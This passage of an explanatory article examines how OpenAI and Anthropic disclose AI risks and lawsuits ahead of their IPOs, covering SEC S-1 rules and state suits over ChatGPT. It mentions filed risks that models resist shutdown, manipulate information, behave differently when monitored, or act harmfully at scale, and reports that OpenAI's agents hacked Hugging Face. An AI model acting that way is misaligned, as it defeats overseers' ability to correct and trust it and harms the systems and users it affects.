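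Brockman's December memo, which put near-term revenue first, is better evidence for the critics. He linked the new priority to the closer scrutiny OpenAI would face as a public company, and Constantin reports no exception for safety research, which rarely produces revenue within six months. The rule governs which projects staff choose. The safety committee can still block a release, but the rule could leave it with less research to base its decisions on. OpenAI has therefore come under pressure from public investors before selling them any shares, while the disclosure duties that might offset that pressure have hardly begun.

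### Dangerous failures and lawsuits in an S-1

The SEC requires a company to describe in its S-1 the important factors that make its shares risky. The company has to judge which risks would matter to an investor, because the SEC does not prescribe a list of AI dangers or set a safety standard. Leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while including an unlikely one does little harm, so lawyers tend to include many risks.

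Anthropic included more than almost anyone. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, Ortutay reports, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. They run to about 69,800 words, four and a half times as many as in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The dangers range from ordinary ones, such as losing key staff, to the following:

- Models could develop too fast for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.
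- AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Models could resist being shut down or manipulate information.
- Models could notice that someone is monitoring them, which makes their safety harder to assess.
- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risk factors. Readers can infer little from the length of the list about how likely Anthropic considers each danger. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine.

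OpenAI will have to be more specific about some failures because they have already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing a security risk as hypothetical after it had discovered an actual flaw. OpenAI's agents have already hacked Hugging Face, so the company would be unwise to warn only that they "could" break into other companies' systems. Rolfes suggests that investors look for details of serious safety incidents and of how a company tests and monitors its models.

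The rules on lawsuits are more precise. A company must describe any important pending case outside its routine business, including the court, the main parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiffs want. It can leave out a claim for damages of up to 10% of its current assets, but it must add together the damages sought in cases that raise largely the same issues. A company with $50 billion of current assets could leave out related claims totaling up to $5 billion, although it might still have to discuss them as risks.

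That exemption could cover many of the wrongful-death suits that accuse ChatGPT of contributing to self-harm and violence. It is less likely to cover suits by state governments, which often seek penalties and product changes as well as damages. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the marketing of ChatGPT. Eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of presenting the chatbot as safe, particularly for children, even though it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for younger users. If a court ordered it to restrict ChatGPT, the lost subscriptions and advertising could matter more to shareholders than a fine.

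On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block the development of more advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs cite executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Frank risk factors can therefore help other people sue a company even if they protect it from claims by its shareholders. Anthropic still went ahead with its share sale six days later.
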